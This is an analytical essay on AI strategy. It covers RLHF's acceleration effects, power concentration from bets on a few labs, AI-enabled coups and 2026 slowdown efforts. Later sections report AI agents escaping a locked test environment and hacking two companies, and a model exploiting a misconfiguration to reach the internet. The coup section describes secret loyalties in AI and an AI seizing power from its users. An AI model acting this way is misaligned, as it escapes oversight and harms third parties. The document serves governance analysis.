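Christiano gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so RLHF mattered little to profits at the time. Others would have adopted it once it became commercially important. Without it, people might also have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. And a week's delay in 2018 would have helped little, because few people were then working to reduce the danger.

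Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT alone had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano replied that this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The formula used earlier for extra computing power gives a similar estimate, 5 to 13 days, for a permanent increase of that size.

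Habryka expected 8–16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment, so each dollar would count three to five times as much. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse. He worried more about the number of companies than about the dates, and he expected regulation to be much more difficult with both Microsoft and Google competing hard.

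The table converts these estimates using Taylor's values and the research team's invented forecast. The last column shows how much the work would have to cut takeover risk in the 2027 scenario to make up for the acceleration.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Cut needed in the 2027 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | a few days (taken as 4) | 0.15 points |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.3–1.0 points |
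| Habryka, for ChatGPT's extra investment | 8–16 weeks | 2.1–4.1 points |

If the work lowered the risk equally in every scenario, a cut about a fifth as large would be enough in each case. By Christiano's estimate of his own work, that is about 0.03 percentage points, which a useful safety method could plausibly achieve. By Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, it would be 0.4 to 0.8 points, or half that for the minimum share he assigns to RLHF.

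Much of the disagreement was about whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only other leading laboratory that had built its own RLHF system, and that many of the same people worked there. Christiano thought that even without him, John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done the same or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up AI.

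Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023, seemed to offer a test. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell a chatbot. Others answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't.

Another commenter thought that Christiano's defence undermined itself, because his work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and he was responsible for the acceleration if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer is right, but it applies to the benefits as well as the harm. A researcher who accepts blame for only a few days of acceleration, because others would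 soon have invented RLHF, can take credit only for what those extra days made possible, not for years of safer models.

Christiano had hoped the extra time would allow an early start on more advanced methods of supervision. He had expected these to begin working on fairly small models, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

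He also thought the stronger case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all. That criticism applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as a whole. Habryka guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, increased investment more than ChatGPT did, so OpenAI's total effect is probably larger than anything in the table.

### What the history leaves open

Nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI. Google might have kept its best models unreleased for years, or it might have built AGI with nobody able to challenge it, as Musk feared. Another company, perhaps one with no interest in safety, might have taken OpenAI's place. The founders did add competitors, and at least some rivals reacted, but the history isn't enough to work out how many months or years they brought AGI forward.

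The three laboratories also aren't independent tests. Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start, and many of Anthropic's first staff came from the same teams. If those teams' approach was mistaken, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably share the mistake.

Responsibility is also hard to divide. If OpenAI needed both Musk's money and Altman's organising to exist, each man can be given all of the credit or blame for it. Adding up their separate effects would count OpenAI twice. The same problem arises when Google, OpenAI and the researchers behind RLHF are each blamed for the whole boom that followed ChatGPT.

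It isn't certain that fear caused the founding. One commenter on the email archive thought a clearer conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented it, while another suspected that Musk would have found some other reason to step in, because people like him want to do the most important job themselves. If ambition was the cause, a less alarming forecast would have changed little.

The benefits are also still uncertain. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Eight years later no company had done so. But if research at these laboratories eventually prevents an AI takeover, that could far outweigh the time lost because of them.

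## Do bets on a few actors help to concentrate power?

A few-actor bet is a strategy that works only if a small number of companies, officials or states decide how AI goes. Examples include founding a careful laboratory, taking a safety job at a leading company, briefing the few White House officials who handle AI, and arguing for one well-run national project. These efforts achieve little if thousands of companies, courts, voters and foreign governments decide instead.

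Leverage weighting favours these bets because one person can meet, persuade or join a group of fifty people, but not an electorate. MacAskill and Taylor say this openly in their Forethought note. Many people in the AI safety community work at or with the leading AI companies, so if transformative AI comes soon, the community will probably have substantial influence over the projects that build it. Those companies would be more likely to adopt the community's methods and to take its less common worries seriously, such as whether AI systems can have experiences. On longer timelines MacAskill and Taylor expect less influence, because the field may be more crowded, governments may run the projects, or China may take the lead.

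Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor can pay for either a researcher at a leading company or experts at a public regulator. The researcher cuts takeover risk by 0.03 percentage points if a few actors decide, and by nothing if many do. The experts cut it by 0.01 percentage points either way. If the donor sees a 50% chance that a few actors will decide, the researcher's expected cut is 0.015 percentage points and the experts' is 0.01.

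Suppose that a good outcome is 10 percentage points less likely when a few actors decide, perhaps because one of them might seize power. The researcher then loses the whole advantage if hiring the researcher makes the few-actor world just 0.05 percentage points more likely. But if a good outcome is 10 points more likely when a few actors decide, the same shift raises the researcher's score to 2. The donor therefore needs to know how much the bet concentrates power and whether that concentration does harm.

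### How the bet can produce the world it needs

Investment is the simplest way for bets on a few actors to help concentrate power. MacAskill and Taylor think that investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable on short timelines, because on longer ones the companies may lose their lead or their shares may crash. They also expect such investments to make the AI safety community fairly rich on the 2027 timeline. Investors who want to spend their gains on safety have a financial reason to hope that the leaders stay ahead.

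Talent probably matters more. A safety researcher who makes a leading company's models more reliable also makes them easier to sell to banks and governments. If the researcher would otherwise have worked for a regulator or a university, the public loses someone who could have checked the company's claims.

Secrecy can have a similar effect. A company that fears misuse or theft may stop publishing its methods and withhold its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This may keep dangerous tools from criminals, but it also means fewer outsiders can compete with the company or notice when it does something wrong.

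Safety rules can favour large companies because testing has fixed costs. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 20% for one with $100 million. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An analysis from Fudan University suggests that his essay also advertises Anthropic's early compliance to investors, though that doesn't show he wants the rules for this reason. The threshold would spare most small companies, so the rules would mainly burden a company trying to catch up with the leaders.

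A national project could concentrate power the most, because a government can remove competitors by order. In the Slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the US government gives the leading company most of its American rivals' computing power, and a small committee oversees what the company builds. A safety team in that world has to convince only the committee, but everyone else also depends on the committee's decisions.

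Any of these steps makes a few-actor world more likely, which makes the next few-actor bet look better, so k in the feedback model is above zero. For donations, k may be only slightly above zero, because even tens of billions of dollars from people worried about AI risk would be small compared with the largest companies' own spending. Policy could matter more, because one law or forced merger can change the number of leading developers.

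Bets on a few actors can also spread power. Bets on OpenAI and Anthropic gave Google two serious rivals it might not otherwise have had. The risk of concentrating power is greatest when planners back whoever is already ahead.

### Ngo's argument and the replies

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community was "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, preferring to hire people who share the community's worries, and trying to keep research and model weights private.

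Ngo thought that the community did this more than most advocacy groups because it judges actions by their results, feels unusual urgency and responsibility, and focuses on elites. These traits also make bets on a few actors attractive. He didn't claim that its members were selfish or that its plans were wrong, but outsiders can't easily check motives, so they often judge a policy by who gains power from it. He listed several kinds of backlash, including criticism of billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism, and an accelerationist movement that defends open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change.

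In a later addition, Ngo warned people against thinking it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Somebody who thinks this way will try to control others who might spoil the plan. When those people resist, the planner becomes more worried and seeks more control, which provokes more resistance. So a bet on a few actors can backfire even if it never gives the planner much power.

Commenters objected that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than any safety group, and would benefit if safety advocates had less influence. This doesn't refute his argument, and his post now acknowledges that AI companies seek power too, but it is a reason to check what would happen if advocates followed his advice. An advocate who avoided everything that powerful companies disliked would leave those companies with more power.

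Others doubted the comparison with other movements. One asked whether safety advocates sought more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, an early socialist group. Ngo said he wasn't sure, and nobody in the exchange had measured it. Some denied that the safety community was a single group, since its organisations have different funders and often oppose one another. Ngo compared them to Episcopalians and Baptists, whose differences seem much larger to members than to outsiders.

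The disagreement about accelerationists is easier to test. Ngo thought that safety advocates' attacks on open-source AI had helped to turn scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. He said he had also met principled libertarians whom SB 1047, the Californian safety bill, had pushed towards accelerationism. A critic replied that people who want AI as fast as possible would have clashed with anyone trying to slow it down. Some conflict was probably coming anyway, but that doesn't explain when the accelerationists organised or whom they recruited. Ngo's evidence on those points is mostly anecdotal.

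A later reviewer on the same forum accepted Ngo's facts but thought his advice was of little use. The reviewer argued that American voters are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that AI safety will become partisan as soon as enough people care about it, unless the US changes its electoral system. On this view, advocates have to choose between public attention and bipartisan agreement, even if they act more cooperatively.

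If the reviewer is right, bets on a few actors are less to blame for the backlash. But polarisation would also make bets on officials riskier. A planner who spends three years winning over a small group in one administration can lose all that influence at the next election, while the powers the planner helped create pass to the winners.

Ngo recommended work that informs the public or prevents any group from gaining too much power, because people are less likely to see it as a power grab. He also advised caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since he expects the danger to become obvious to more people as AI improves. If timelines are very short, that may not happen in time, which is one reason people who expect AI soon are tempted to ignore this advice.

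### Amodei's coalition and its critics

The best-known bet on a few states is Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. In his 2024 version, the coalition would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior while offering to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its enemies found it better to stop competing.

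By 2026 Amodei's list of the coalition's aims no longer included scaling quickly. The coalition would still share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and organise a common defence, but members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. He hopes that the whole world will eventually join. He favours seeking a lead because he thinks that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and that AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

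The physicist Max Tegmark answered the 2024 version in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the plan a "suicide race", as in Grace's game where everybody loses if anybody builds. He thought companies would probably learn how to build AGI before they learned how to control it, so a coalition that scaled quickly would only lose control first. He also thought pursuing the plan would virtually guarantee that China did the same.

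One reader replied that the disagreement was really about whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably accept some extra risk from AI to keep dictators from winning, but anyone who thinks a hurried AGI will almost certainly escape control would gain nothing by taking that risk.

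As an alternative, Tegmark wants countries to keep developing "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, under national safety standards. AGI would not be allowed until its developers could give a numerical safety guarantee, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He expects the US and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following them. This is also a bet on a few actors, since it relies on two governments. But the governments would use their power to stop AGI rather than own it, so the plan might do less to concentrate power if those governments later fell into the wrong hands.

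Tegmark has since divided the safety community into camps, one of which thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it safely. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a forum post about the split, claims that most of the money, power and influence in effective altruism supports that camp. The writer gave no figures and asked readers for counterexamples, so the claim is one disappointed member's impression.

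In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) accepts much of Amodei's case for regulation but thinks a closed group of states can't carry out that regulation. An engineered disease or an AI system that has escaped control would threaten members and non-members alike. The coalition would also have trouble inspecting projects in countries it excluded, and those countries would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan prefers institutions that include rivals, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

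He acknowledges that inspection is hard. Negotiators spent about a decade on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the US rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early, through the United Nations. Wide membership doesn't by itself spread power, though. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids every other member to build the bomb.

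A critic in Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that he is handing more power to a US military led by a president the critic considers dangerous. The critic's political judgement is open to dispute, but the coalition does depend on its strongest member remaining a democracy. Amodei's proposed limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance are meant to make it more likely to remain one. If the coalition gained its lead before its members adopted those limits, the rest of the world could do little to insist on them.

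### Should there be one Western project?

Calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI raise the question of whether the West should have only one AGI developer. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging the existing projects would probably do more harm than good. They emphasise how uncertain this is, and add that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good.

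Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more computing power and staff than any company has now, and no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so the public might get weaker AI, later and at a higher price. It would also work closely with the government, which would then be less able to act as an independent check.

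A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could regulate the companies without merging them. Rivals also have reasons to be careful, since they examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

Pooling American computing power in a merged project might lengthen the US lead over China and leave more time for safety work. But China might do the same, and bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas could slow the merged project. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it would also find it politically harder to stop and use its lead for safety.

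The effect on security is similarly uncertain. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of losing its model weights to thieves. The chance that at least one does is then about 27%. A single project is safer if its chance is below that, which seems likely with government protection. But it would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks. One reader thought several projects could never be as secure as one, because a thief needs to breach only the weakest.

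Some people favour a merger because they think it will happen anyway, either because AGI will become so expensive that only one project can afford it or because the government will take over for reasons of national security. They argue that it would then be better to start early and design the project well. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would follow, but they don't accept that a merger is inevitable. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both make money. Governments can also control a technology through contracts and regulation without owning the only project.

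The belief that a merger is inevitable could be self-fulfilling. People who would prefer several projects may push for a single project because they expect it, and officials may then take their support as a sign that experts want it. Advocates who want to improve a future merger without making it more likely could work on safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several, such as better security and tests for hidden loyalties in AI systems. Hadshar and Davidson recommend this kind of work.

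Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks it is 50% might accept much more concentration of power to reduce it, but would still have to believe that a merger reduces it. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to intensify the race with China.

### How a few people could seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) why advanced AI could make a power grab easier. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other people, some of whom may refuse. AI systems trained to obey whoever was in charge could do these people's work without refusing. Somebody could also give AI systems a secret loyalty that would remain after governments and armies started using them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them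 to plan and act faster than anyone else could respond.

These routes all become easier when fewer organisations build advanced AI. With several developers, outside experts have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty, and no group can easily keep a large advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case, in which AI progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI could decide what happens to the world, including whether to give any power back.

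Planners can't simply accept a higher risk of a coup to lower the risk of AI takeover, because a coup could make takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with a great deal of power, and couldn't easily ask others to monitor it. If the AI had its own goals, it could then take control from the coup's leaders.

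MacAskill and Taylor estimated for Forethought the chance that, if AI doesn't take over, the world avoids extreme power concentration (control by fewer than 20 people). Taylor's estimates are 76% on the 2027 timeline, 80% on the 2035 one and 75% on the 2045 one. MacAskill's are 80.1%, 86.5% and 80.1%.

The totals change little between dates, but Taylor's reasons for them change a lot. She thinks the US has an 85%, 55% and 35% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage on the three timelines. Combined with her estimates for coups in a dominant US and for Chinese dominance, these give roughly the following risks.

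| Full automation by the end of | Power grab in a dominant US | Concentration under a dominant China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18.7% | 5% | 23.7% |
| 2035 | 5.5% | 15% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 2.5% | 25% | 27.5% |

The last total is slightly higher than the 25% that her published figure implies. On the 2027 timeline, nearly four fifths of the danger comes from Americans, and MacAskill's inputs imply a share of almost nine tenths. A planner who prepares for 2027 by strengthening the leading American projects therefore strengthens the most likely source of a power grab in that scenario. On the 2035 timeline, helping the US keep its lead looks better, because most of the danger Taylor sees comes from China.

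These estimates also imply a limit on how much a project that reduces takeover risk can concentrate power before it does more harm than good. If the chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 scenario is 60%, as assumed before, a project that raises it by one percentage point breaks even if it also raises the risk of extreme concentration by about 1.3 points, on either researcher's figures. This calculation treats a future under a tiny group as worthless. If such a future were half as good as one without that group in charge, the limit would be almost 3 points on Taylor's figures.

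Taylor gives detailed reasons for her concentration estimates, but the estimates are still guesses about events nobody has seen. The comparison between dates depends heavily on her view that half of the futures in which China dominates end with a handful of people in control. Even so, she and MacAskill agree that the risk is around one in five on the 2027 timeline, so a planner who ignores it on that timeline is leaving out a very large risk.

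### The case for having only a few developers

Dangerous AI could be worse in many hands than in few. Suppose each organisation or person with a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. With three holders, the yearly chance is 0.3%. With a thousand, it is 63%. Someone who believes that AI will soon make it easy to design biological weapons, and that defences will be weak, has a strong reason to want very few holders, even at some risk to democracy.

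A few developers may also find it easier to slow down together. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, a handful of executives were enough to show whether the leading companies were interested, whereas thirty companies would have included more doubters. *AI centralization and the one ring*, which argues against letting one project reach advanced AI first, concedes that spreading development across many projects could make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

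Having only a few developers also helps regulators. Amodei's proposed testing is practical partly because few companies can afford to train the largest models, so inspectors would know which companies to visit. An agency with a hundred good engineers could examine five companies closely but not five hundred. Voters and journalists may also find it easier to blame one well-known company than a long chain of small suppliers, if the company hasn't grown too powerful to punish.

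The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world over decades. They oppose centring AI policy on "nonproliferation", which means limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers. Such limits are hard to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls, and they leave everyone unprepared once a model spreads beyond those developers. The limits can also make society more fragile, because if everyone relies on the same few models, a single flaw affects everyone.

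They favour resilience, which includes better cyber defence, stronger protection against epidemics, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In the invented example, if such defences cut each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by 99%, a thousand holders would together produce a chance of only 1%. The choice between restricting access and building resilience therefore depends on how well defences can work. Cyber defence looks fairly promising, since defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Biology may be harder, because a virus can spread faster than a country can make and distribute vaccines.

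Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related objection to *AI 2027* in July 2025. In the scenario's Race ending, a superintelligent AI kills humanity with biological weapons. Buterin pointed out that AI also makes enormous advances in medicine in the same scenario, and asked why people's defences would have improved so little. If hospitals, homes and other countries also had powerful AI, they could protect themselves with cleaner air, early detection of new diseases and more secure computers.

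His objection also counts against trying to give a well-meaning leader a decisive advantage. If defence can keep up, helping others to stay close behind the leader is safer than putting everyone at the leader's mercy. He still thought that slowing AI down would help, because defences take time to build. But his argument is weaker if progress is extremely sudden, because installing air filters in a hundred million buildings takes years, even if an AI can design a better filter in an afternoon.

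So bets on a few actors are most reasonable for someone who expects a sudden takeoff and weak defences. But the belief that defences will be weak can become self-fulfilling. If funders conclude that only the leading laboratories matter and stop paying for air filters and secure software, the world will have weaker defences when it needs them.

### Sharing control

Some designs aim to keep the safety benefits of having only a few developers while preventing any of them from using its power freely. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting a single project train and safety-test the largest models but requiring it to share them with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. If there are several projects, they suggest that each should need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A government could also make the leading developer sell rivals the weights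 of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, to keep its lead from growing too large.

They see a weakness in applying such limits to a single project. Competing companies have to keep selling access to stay ahead of their rivals. If a monopoly sells access only because a rule requires it, the government can drop the rule, or the monopoly may become powerful enough to ignore it. Limits on a monopoly would therefore have to be working before it became that powerful.

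Forethought has also explored AGI projects that several governments would control together. One model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the US and other countries set up in 1964, in which countries held shares and votes. A similar AGI project would treat the technology as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment. Other governments would get a say and part of the income, and the US might keep enough votes to be willing to join. The project would still be a bet on a few actors, but no single government could easily use it against the others. As of early October 2026, it remained a proposal.

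Outside auditing is closer to practice. Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI. He would let a public agency or licensed private auditors test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model only if it failed on one of these risks, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism. He also wants companies to divide power internally and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

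Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, which is a voluntary version of this. As of early October 2026 the promises were only weeks old, so they show that leading companies will accept auditors in principle, but they don't show that auditors can restrain those companies. A company can also withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

Auditors could limit a company's power only if they could publish findings that the company dislikes and somebody else chose and paid them. An auditor without that independence might help to concentrate power by making a leading company look accountable, which would weaken the case for rules that the company can't cancel.

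## Can acting on a feared scenario make it less likely?

Auditors can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but someone first has to persuade the company to make one. People who publish warnings about AI often hope to persuade companies to slow down. If they succeed, their forecast is self-defeating, and k in the feedback model is below zero.

### Grace's case for slowing AI

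In her 2022 essay, which contains the three games, Grace mainly complained that people who thought AI might kill everyone told each other not to speed it up but dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Many of them had spent more than a decade on the ambitious goal of designing a safe superintelligence. She thought they were applying a double standard, because they worked enormously hard on technical obstacles but stopped thinking when the obstacles were political. She only tentatively favoured trying to slow AI, and mostly wanted people to consider it.

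Some people dismissed the idea because they believed that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace answered by listing technologies that she guessed were valuable and that people had held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. By her account, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, halted some of their own experiments and then agreed on guidelines. Most countries have barely pursued genetically modifying humans, without any explicit agreement between them, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

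The list shows that restraint is fairly common. But Grace chose the examples because people had held back, so they can't show how often restraint fails. Few of these technologies would let one country overpower the rest, so a government that bans cloning, for example, doesn't have to fear conquest by a neighbour that allows it. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, and although governments have slowed their spread, several built them anyway.

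Grace also argued that coordination often needs no treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit from eating it. People who admire Victorian clothes don't wear them to work, because it would look odd. Countries with similar interests can pass similar laws without negotiating. If advanced AI would probably kill its makers, not building it would be like not eating sand, and good information might be enough to stop them. This works less well if the makers think they have a decent chance of controlling the AI.

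A later reviewer of the essay thought it had probably been very influential. Around the time it appeared, the reviewer and many others changed strategy, and slowing AI became a much more common goal. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT only three weeks before the essay, so some of them might have changed strategy anyway.

Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown. In 2026 several of those leaders said publicly that AI should slow down.

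### The July letter

In early June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, according to the AI education firm SmarterX.

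The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in 6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

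The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The incident probably helped attract signatures and attention. But the letter was about AI automating its own development, which Anthropic had warned about weeks before the disclosure, so that warning explains the letter's subject better than the incident does. The letter didn't itself delay any model. The signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

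### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did stop some training that summer. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause. As a second reason, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

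The company later said the pause lasted two weeks and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. AFP reported that the company still began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the pause probably delayed that model by weeks, if at all.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause*.

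Both pauses are weak evidence that forecasts restrain anyone. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash is responding to the crash, and OpenAI might have stopped after these breaches even if nobody had predicted an AI takeover. Earlier warnings may still have helped, because people who had read about AI systems escaping human control were probably quicker to see the Hugging Face attack as a sign of worse to come. Others might have fixed the security hole and carried on. Outsiders can't tell how much this mattered at OpenAI.

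### Amodei's appeal and the response

Both a forecast and an incident prompted Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. He hoped that slowing down would give researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability.

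Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look responsible. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers called the essay a marketing ploy. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful can also attract customers and investors. But Amodei had been writing about these dangers for years and was asking for rules that would bind his own company, so commercial interest probably isn't the whole explanation.

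Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the appeal. They would make up a good part of any list of the ten most relevant leaders, yet no large slowdown had followed by early December. Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Grace's guess may still be right if these leaders agreed in public but weren't convinced enough to accept large losses. They may also have been convinced but felt unable to stop while their rivals continued.

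President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei has since welcomed the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies because it calls for steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. But neither the accord nor the US–China talks set a limit on the pace of development.

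### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best evidence that a forecast can restrain a company came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He said that AI couldn't yet build its successors without people but might soon be able to, so Anthropic was delaying an expensive project because of something that hadn't happened yet.

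This is open to doubt, because outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November. The company had first sold shares to the public that month and was preparing for an incoming Democratic-controlled Congress, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reported. It had also just released the models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so it had something new to sell during the delay. Incidents elsewhere mattered too, since Amodei had urged every AI company in September to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

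Whether the delay postponed advanced AI depends on the other companies. If Anthropic leads its closest rival by four weeks, a six-week pause postpones the first arrival of a new ability by only four weeks, because the rival gets there first. If Anthropic isn't in the lead, its pause doesn't postpone that arrival unless others follow its example. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which gives much of its space to critics of the plan.

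If every leading company had waited six weeks, the research team's invented forecast would imply a shift of about 0.7 percentage points of probability from the 2027 scenario to later dates. On Taylor's values, that would be worth about as much as cutting takeover risk in the 2027 scenario by 1.5 percentage points. A pause by one company is worth much less as a delay, and the work done during it may matter more than the delay itself. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved staff to security and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

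Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to develop more capable ones, though it can use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60–90 days. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the new model's extra speed. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days delays progress by W × (1 − 1/s) days.

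| Extra speed from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 days lost | 8 days lost |
| 50% | 4.7 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 100% | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

A developer therefore loses little by waiting while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, but loses more as self-improvement speeds up. This suits the wait's purpose, which is to stop self-improvement from accelerating out of control. But even in the bottom row, Anthropic loses only a week per model under its voluntary version.

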